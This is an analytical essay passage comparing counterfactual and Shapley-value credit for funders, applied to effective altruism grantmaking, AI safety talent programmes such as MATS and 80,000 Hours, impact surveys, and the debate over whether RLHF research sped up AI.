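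Counterfactual credit can't mislead a single donor in this way. It equals the total with Alice's donation minus the total without it, and the total without it is the same whatever she decides to fund. So if she correctly predicts what everyone else will do, the option that gives her the most counterfactual credit always produces the highest total. The best possible outcome is therefore always stable under counterfactual credit, because no donor can improve on it alone, but it may be unstable under Shapley credit, as it is here.

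A different baseline would correct the Shapley calculation. So far, Alice's value on her own has depended on which project she picked. We could instead set it at 10 in both cases, because without Bob she would have funded the project worth 10. Her Shapley credit is then (10 + 0)/2 = 5 for duplicating and (10 + 4)/2 = 7 for the other project, so she makes the right choice.

With this baseline, her decision changes only one number in the calculation, the total for all the parties together. A higher total therefore always means a higher Shapley share, so the two kinds of credit always favour the same option. But the baseline also removes the advantage Shapley credit had in Sempere's opening example. If Alice and Bob both fund P, her share is 7.5. If she alone switches to Q, the total falls to 10 and her share to 5, so they both stay with P and the total remains 15.

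### Funders who respond to each other

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023), David Manheim defended Shapley credit as a way to make effective altruists better partners. Donors who pay for bed nets may say they saved a life for $5,000, although local organisations distributed the nets, health officials collected the malaria data, and somebody else paid for the distribution. Manheim also objected to effective altruists hoping that "non-EA money" will pay for a project so that they can spend their own elsewhere. One of his examples was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had examined whether its malaria grants led other large funders, such as the Global Fund, to give less. He thought funders who share a goal should work out together how to achieve it, rather than each trying to get the others to pay.

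As a compromise, the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested using Shapley credit only when the other parties' decisions are still "live". If Bob has already committed his money, only Alice's decision is live, and with one party Shapley credit and counterfactual credit are the same. Manheim accepted this but argued that large funders' decisions are nearly always live, because they set new budgets every year and respond to what the others did.

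Ord's condition solves the duplication problem when Bob has already started, but not when both donors are free to choose. Suppose each can fund either the project worth 10 or the one worth 4. If both fund the larger project, each has a Shapley credit of 5, and neither wants to switch to the smaller one. If they start with one project each, the donor funding the smaller one can raise their credit from 4 to 5 by switching to the larger. Under Shapley credit they therefore always end up with a total of 10. Under counterfactual credit, two donors funding the same project each have a credit of zero, so one of them switches and the total rises to 14.

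Manheim's example was the race for a Covid-19 vaccine. Three Western vaccines won approval in December 2020, and none of them seems to have made much counterfactual difference, since the other two would have been available. If three teams each had an independent 50 percent chance of success, each had a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5 percent, but the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5 percent. Manheim feared that funders who valued each team at 12.5 percent would sometimes fund none of them when they should have funded at least one.

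A commenter replied that 12.5 percent is the right figure only for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If they drop out, the remaining team's figure rises to 50 percent. The commenter then tried a case in which a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2:

| Teams | Chance of a vaccine | Net benefit | Added by the last team, after its cost | Each team's Shapley credit, after its cost |
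|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |

Each team's Shapley credit is positive even with three teams, so all three go ahead and the net benefit is 1, when it would be 2 if one stayed out. Vasco Grilo, who corrected the commenter's calculation of the Shapley credit, pointed out that a positive figure means only that taking part is better than doing nothing. A team should also consider its other options. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a team with another project worth 0.2 after costs would still prefer the vaccine, even though the total net benefit would be 1.2 higher if it switched.

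Other commenters argued that funders need only model counterfactuals better. If a grant to a malaria charity will make the Global Fund give less next year, the funder should predict that reduction and subtract its effect from the grant's benefit. The charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship already estimated what outside donors would have done with their money if its new charities had not raised it. One commenter added that donors can try to maximise the total benefit, which equals the sum of everyone's Shapley credit, without calculating any shares, and that a donor who maximises only their own share may do redundant work to get credit.

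Manheim conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" and edited the post. But he complained that telling funders to model counterfactuals better is just telling them to get the right answer, and doesn't help them cooperate.

This complaint has some force when funders want different things. Suppose two funders, each with enough money for one project, both value a malaria programme at 10. Each also has a favourite project that it values at 6 and the other values at nothing. If one pays for the malaria programme and the other funds its own favourite, the first gets 10 and the second gets 16. If both fund their favourites, each gets 6. Each may correctly predict that the other would step in, and hold back for that reason. More accurate predictions won't settle which of them should pay. They could instead agree to split the cost of the malaria programme and put the rest of their money into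 their favourites. If half a favourite is worth 3, each then gets 13.

The Shapley value is a sensible rule for dividing the bill in such an agreement, because it treats funders in the same position alike and doesn't reward whoever waits longest. It is much less useful for choosing the project, since funders have to compare the totals for different plans to do that.

### Benefits that arrive all at once

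Predicting a grant's effect is hardest when nothing happens until a project reaches a certain size. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for assuming that the next donations will do about as much good per dollar as recent ones did. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". The assumption works for bed nets, because the next thousand nets protect about as many people as the last thousand.

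It fails for benefits that come in lumps. In Côté and Steuwer's example, a farmer needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who judged the second worker by the first would never hire anyone. She can decide whether to hire both by comparing the value of a cleared field with two workers' wages. Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value gives the right answer because it credits both workers equally, but how the credit is divided makes no difference to whether she should hire them.

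Côté and Steuwer are most concerned with harmful customs that people follow because everyone else does. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. When families abandon such a custom early, their daughters may find it harder to marry, but once enough families have stopped, the rest quickly follow. A campaign can therefore look useless for years under myopic marginalism and then succeed almost at once.

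Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value would in principle measure a campaign's worth, but donors rarely have the information to calculate it. Donors would have to know how many families it takes to end the custom, and one country's history is weak evidence about another's. A counterfactual estimate needs the same information, so this problem is not a reason to prefer either kind of credit.

Donors can still make an estimate if they are willing to guess. Parfit argued that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should count at its full expected value, using the example of a vote with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Suppose that ending a custom is worth 1 million, and that the number of families it takes is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. Each family that a campaign persuades has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one, so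 persuading it is worth 1,000 on average, before subtracting what the family itself may lose. If the true range is 1 to 10,000, the average falls to 100. An evaluator who can't tell which range is right can't say whether the campaign is better value than bed nets.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that effective altruists may reasonably donate to either direct aid or campaigns. Some will prefer charities with well-measured results, and others will accept more uncertainty to promote liberty or justice, which direct aid seldom does. Donors can still favour campaigns that are well organised, open about their work and good at meeting their own goals. Côté and Steuwer also accept that even unreliable Shapley estimates may reliably rank some programmes above others.

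## AI safety organisations that estimate their own impact

AI safety donors rely heavily on what the organisations they fund report about themselves. Nobody can observe how many disasters an organisation has prevented, so most published estimates count things that are easier to measure, such as researchers trained, jobs filled or papers written. An organisation's counterfactual contribution is the part of that count that would not have happened without it, and organisations have mostly tried to estimate this by asking the people they helped.

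### What participants say would have happened

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work or help them move into it. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Every counterfactual the programmes mentioned came from participants. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25 percent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term. After the audit appeared, another programme, ML4Good, published its own impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but no comparison group.

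MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, publishes more about its own impact than most AI safety organisations. Its latest alumni survey covered 123 people in the third quarter of 2025. MATS treats the answers as an upper bound on its impact, because successful and enthusiastic alumni are more likely to reply. When asked how the fellowship had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together, since skills were the most common single answer. The distinction between skills and credentials matters because a better researcher may do work that nobody else would have done, while someone with a stronger CV may only get a job that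 another applicant would have got.

The survey's employment figures provide little evidence of what MATS caused, and they are hard to interpret. The cohort table shows 83 to 100 percent of respondents at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives a range of "50–80%+". Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, has told donors that 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded organisations or teams. He did not estimate how many would have done so without the fellowship.

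An earlier MATS study, from 2024, asked alumni whether they would have published without the programme. It received responses from 72 people, 46 percent of those who had attended the first four programmes, and 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68 percent of respondents, about 49 people, had published any alignment research, so the 78 percent presumably refers to about 38 of those 49. If "possibly" means a 30 percent chance and "probably" means 80 percent, MATS was the reason that somewhere between 11 and 30 of them published. Narrowing that range would require knowing how many gave each answer.

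In the same study, 30 percent of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people. That is plausible, but alumni may also have been willing to attend unpaid because the fellowship is valuable.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster. Elsewhere, Kidd said MATS should be compared with junior researchers applying for a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor takes them on. By that comparison, many alumni would have become safety researchers without MATS, but a little later. If MATS starts a ten-year career six months earlier and the researcher retires at the same age, it has added half a year of research. Crediting MATS with the whole career would overstate its contribution about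 twentyfold.

### A comparison with the applicants who just missed out

Programmes already score their applicants, so they could learn more about their impact, without asking anybody's opinion, by comparing those who barely got in with those who barely missed. The two groups should be about equally able, and public profiles often show who works in AI safety 18 months later. Thomas-Walters recommends this method, called a regression discontinuity design, because it requires no change to how programmes choose people.

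Small cohorts are the main practical obstacle. With 60 people in each group, about half of whom end up in AI safety, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 9 percentage points. A programme that raised that proportion by 10 points could easily appear to have no effect. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programmes.

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good objected that the comparison would leave out the three best participants in a group of 15, who often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points could be right, in which case the comparison would help a donor decide whether to pay for a few more places but would not show whether the programme as a whole is worth its cost.

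Applicants who narrowly miss one fellowship may join another, so comparing them with accepted applicants measures what the fellowship adds when the others exist. If several fellowships are close substitutes, each might show an effect near zero, even though closing all of them would do great damage. Combining their data would not solve this problem, because many rejected applicants would still have had similar training.

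### Two safeguards against one accident

A simpler example illustrates the two kinds of credit. Suppose an accident will happen unless a safeguard stops it, and two organisations have each built a safeguard that has a 0.9 probability of stopping it, independently of the other. Together, the safeguards stop the accident with a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

Each organisation's counterfactual contribution is 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09, which is the probability that its safeguard works and the other fails. Its Shapley share is (0.9 + 0.09)/2 = 0.495.

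| Number of safeguards | Probability of stopping the accident | Counterfactual contribution of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.333 |

Suppose the accident would cost $100 million and one safeguard already exists. A donor deciding whether to fund a second should use its counterfactual value, which is $9 million. At a price of $20 million it would be a waste, even though its Shapley share is worth $49.5 million. But if the donor wants to divide a prize between the two organisations after both have done the work, the counterfactual contributions understate what they achieved. Those contributions add up to only 0.18, while the two safeguards together reduced the probability of an accident by 0.99. The Shapley shares add up to the full 0.99.

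Real safeguards often fail for the same reason, for example because both rely on a model that misses the same kind of attack. In the extreme case, the second safeguard never works when the first fails. Its counterfactual contribution then falls from 0.09 to 0, but its Shapley share only falls from 0.495 to 0.45. A donor choosing a second safeguard most needs to know how much protection it would add, and the Shapley share barely reflects this.

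### Placements and vacancies

80,000 Hours, which helps people find careers it considers high-impact, increasingly asks employers about its results. For its *Half-year update* covering the second half of 2025, it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements made through its job board. In the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about 20.8 percent of the top candidates. Employers have less reason to exaggerate than grateful participants do, but they may not know whether a candidate would have seen the vacancy elsewhere.

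80,000 Hours also sends employers lists of promising candidates. From 2023 to mid-2025, it ran 491 such searches and learned of 24 placements in which the searches had some counterfactual effect. In 15 cases, it said the role would probably have stayed unfilled otherwise. Its evidence was that the employer had not been considering the person and the person had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the person would not otherwise have got the job, but the employer might still have hired someone else.

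The earliest counts by 80,000 Hours relied more on users' own accounts. By the end of 2013, it had collected 107 "significant plan changes", over 60 of them through a survey, according to its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014). It counted a plan change as significant if someone's plans had shifted by 20 percent and the shift was plausibly due to 80,000 Hours.

Thomas-Walters points out that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. A rough formula combines the two conditions:

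programme's contribution = probability that the person would not otherwise have got the job × (value of the person's work − value of the next candidate's work)

If there is a 0.8 probability that the person got the job because of the programme, and their work is worth 100 while the next candidate's would have been worth 90, the programme contributed 0.8 × (100 − 90) = 8. A full calculation would also include what each of them would have done without this job.

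Nuño Sempere used a vacancy to illustrate Shapley credit. A post produces a benefit of 100, and any of n applicants could fill it equally well. The employer's counterfactual contribution is 100 and each applicant's is zero if there are at least two. The employer is the one necessary party, so by the formula used for an operator and its agents:

employer's Shapley share = 100 × n / (n + 1)

The applicants equally divide whatever the employer doesn't receive. With seven applicants, the employer should receive 87.5 and each applicant 1.79. *Shapley values* instead gives 85.71 and 2.38, which are the figures for six applicants. Sempere also guessed that the employer's share was (n − 1)/n, which is right only if n counts the employer as well as the applicants.

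| Equally good applicants | Employer's Shapley share | Each applicant's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 2.38 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 1.79 |

Training one more equally good applicant for this post adds nothing, while creating another post would add 100. Training is worth more if the field has more good posts than people to fill them. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If she is right, counts of junior placements overstate how much these programmes add.

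### One researcher, several claims

80,000 Hours counts a place at MATS as a placement. MATS can then count the same person's research job, the employer can count the research, and Coefficient Giving, which funds both 80,000 Hours and MATS, can count the whole career. If all of them were necessary, every claim is correct, as it was for the four outreach programmes that reported the same $1,000 donation. But Coefficient Giving can't add up its grantees' reports to find out what its grants achieved. Under Shapley values, each of the five parties, including the researcher, would get a fifth of the credit for the work.

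The claims also depend on which parties we count. For the post with seven applicants, the employer's Shapley share was 87.5 when we took the funding for granted. If we also count a funder, and the employer and funder are both necessary, each has a share of 48.6 and the applicants divide the remaining 2.8.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal describes a survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which granted over $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of people working to prevent global catastrophes. In 2023, the team asked 329 people who worked on such risks, or seemed likely to, for the four main influences on their careers. Sixty percent named, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up in 25 percent of the answers, 80,000 Hours in 20 percent and MATS in 2 percent.

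These percentages overlap, because each person could name four influences. The 60 percent figure avoids double counting among the team's grantees, but a major influence may not have been a necessary one. The survey also left out people who had received the same help and gone into other work, so it can't show how often the help succeeds.

Individual careers show the overlap more clearly. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about superintelligence in his first week at university and later a grant for safety research. He then attended MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangers. In the 2024 alumni study, MATS quotes the claim that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Even if this is true, Apollo might not exist without the grant or the book either, and it certainly would not exist without Hobbhahn. The founders of Timaeus, another research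 organisation, thought that something like their research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had helped speed it up by more than a year.

### Research years, social returns and viewer minutes

Some funders and programmes also put a value on each outcome. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* reported grants of about $13.1 million to 28 career organisations, most of them outside AI safety. It estimated that each dollar would produce about $5,500 of social benefit, but called its estimates, which covered about 85 percent of the recommended grants, early and uncertain. It judged career-advice programmes by how many moves into high-impact careers they could bring about for their budget. Only an enormous error in the counterfactual would make grants with such a return look bad. If nine in ten of the moves would have happened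 anyway and the estimate had overlooked this, each dollar would still produce about $550. The value placed on a career therefore matters at least as much as the counterfactual.

Kidd says Coefficient Giving has also done several detailed evaluations of MATS but has not published them. Kidd thinks these evaluations may be better than an outside one because judging AI safety work takes specialist knowledge. Other commenters replied that publishing them would let people check them and help other programmes improve.

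The most explicit published model is from the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 estimated the effects of several training programmes and events in quality-adjusted research years. A year of work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the topic more relevant, and less if it happens later. A programme's benefit is the expected number of these years with it minus the expected number without it.

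| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event appears over 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. But for the student programmes, the Center says in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* that it obtained most of its assumptions second-hand after "a short moment of thought". It had not discussed the Atlas figures with the main organisers. Even if the figure for the social event were a hundred times too high, the event would still look better than the student group, so parts of the ranking might hold despite large errors. The comparison is much less useful for deciding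 how to spend millions, because nobody can repeat a $5,200 event hundreds of times with the same effect.

Timing can also change the results. The Center valued research at 20 percent less for each year of delay, so a research year eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a PhD, counts for about a sixth of one today. Someone who thinks research will become 20 percent more valuable each year would count it as 4.3 of today's research years. The second estimate is about 26 times the first, even if both assume the same chance that the student would have become a researcher anyway. The model also ignores interactions between programmes, so if a student group and a workshop were both necessary for the same career, it could credit the full career to each.

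Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, evaluated videos, some of which their organisation, Manifund, had helped to fund. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025) gives their measure as:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × quality of the audience × fidelity of the message × alignment of the message

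This formula does not account for what the viewers would have watched otherwise, so two channels that compete for the same audience could each get full credit for minutes the other would have attracted. 80,000 Hours suggests that its video viewers are less likely than its readers to have found it some other way, which raises the value of a video, but that they are probably less engaged. It values an hour of watching at between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website.

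### "Someone else would have done it"

People also use the counterfactual to excuse harm. In Sempere's example, ten people each release a dangerous model, but only the first release does any damage. Each person can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. This defence against blame is no better than the same argument from the two careless campers.

The claim that others would release the model anyway is relevant to someone still deciding whether to release it, but only to the extent that it is true. Sempere sets the damage at 10 million. If each of the other nine people independently has a 50 percent chance of releasing the model, the probability that none of them does is 1 in 512, so releasing it adds about 19,500 to the expected damage. If the others are certain to release it a month later, releasing it now still causes an extra month of harm.

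The same argument can discount good work too heavily. An applicant who beats an equally good rival adds nothing to that post, but frees the rival to do other work. Suppose the post is worth 100 whoever fills it, the rival's other option is worth 40 and the applicant's is worth 30. The total is 140 if the applicant takes the post and 130 if the rival does, so the applicant should take it.

Anyone who uses replaceability has to apply it to both good and bad effects. A company that says its competitors would have built a dangerous feature anyway can't claim full credit for a safety measure that those competitors would also have introduced. But good and bad effects may not be equally replaceable, and much of a well-known dispute about AI safety research depends on whether they are.

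### Work that may do both good and harm

The dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the sort they prefer. RLHF made language models better behaved but also more useful, which may have attracted investment and brought dangerous AI closer.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defended that work, arguing that researchers have to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, and that more ambitious safety methods use many of the same techniques. He thought the commercial effect was small because companies could get nearly the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF eventually anyway. He guessed that the work had brought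 powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

In a comment thread on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one commenter argued that RLHF was the main reason ChatGPT succeeded where GPT-3 had not, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano gave more weight to a convenient chat interface and better underlying models. Their views moved closer once the commenter explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. But Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter thought it was about 8 to 16.

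Christiano first objected that if every important event in AI had such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. This objection resembles the efficiency principle, but Christiano later pointed out that the variances must add up, not the effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

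Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that it matters when and how people do things, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma, but developing RLHF earlier also brings its commercial uses forward. Christiano's defence is strongest if imitation could have matched RLHF's commercial value but not what safety researchers learned from it.

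Additivity allows the safety benefit and the harm to be divided separately. In a hypothetical example, safety researchers develop a training method and a company uses it. The safety benefit is 60 units and requires both parties. The company's faster progress causes 40 units of harm, but the company would have caused 30 of those with another method.

| | Researchers alone | Company alone | Both | Researchers' Shapley share | Company's Shapley share |
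|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Harm from faster progress | 0 | −30 | −40 | −5 | −35 |
| Net effect | 0 | −30 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

Dividing the net effect gives the same figures as dividing the safety gain and the harm separately and adding the results. Counterfactual contributions add up in the same way, giving the researchers 60 − 10 = 50. So people who disagree about the harm can still agree that the researchers' share of the safety gain is 30. A critic might think that the company had no other method and that the harm was 80. The researchers' share of the harm would then be −40, and their net figure would fall from 25 to −10.

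An organisation can subtract the harm of speeding up AI progress from its safety benefits only if both are measured in the same unit, and there is no agreed rate for converting weeks of faster progress into safety lessons. A net figure may also be inappropriate for some purposes. A donor wants to know the net effect, but someone harmed by the faster progress may reasonably refuse to treat the safety benefit as compensation.

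Organisations that count placements usually assume that every job in AI safety does good. In its 2024 study, MATS listed three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, including two in pretraining at Anthropic, helping to build models that other alumni try to make safe. Another alumnus said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and gave a less than 70 percent chance that this change was for the better.
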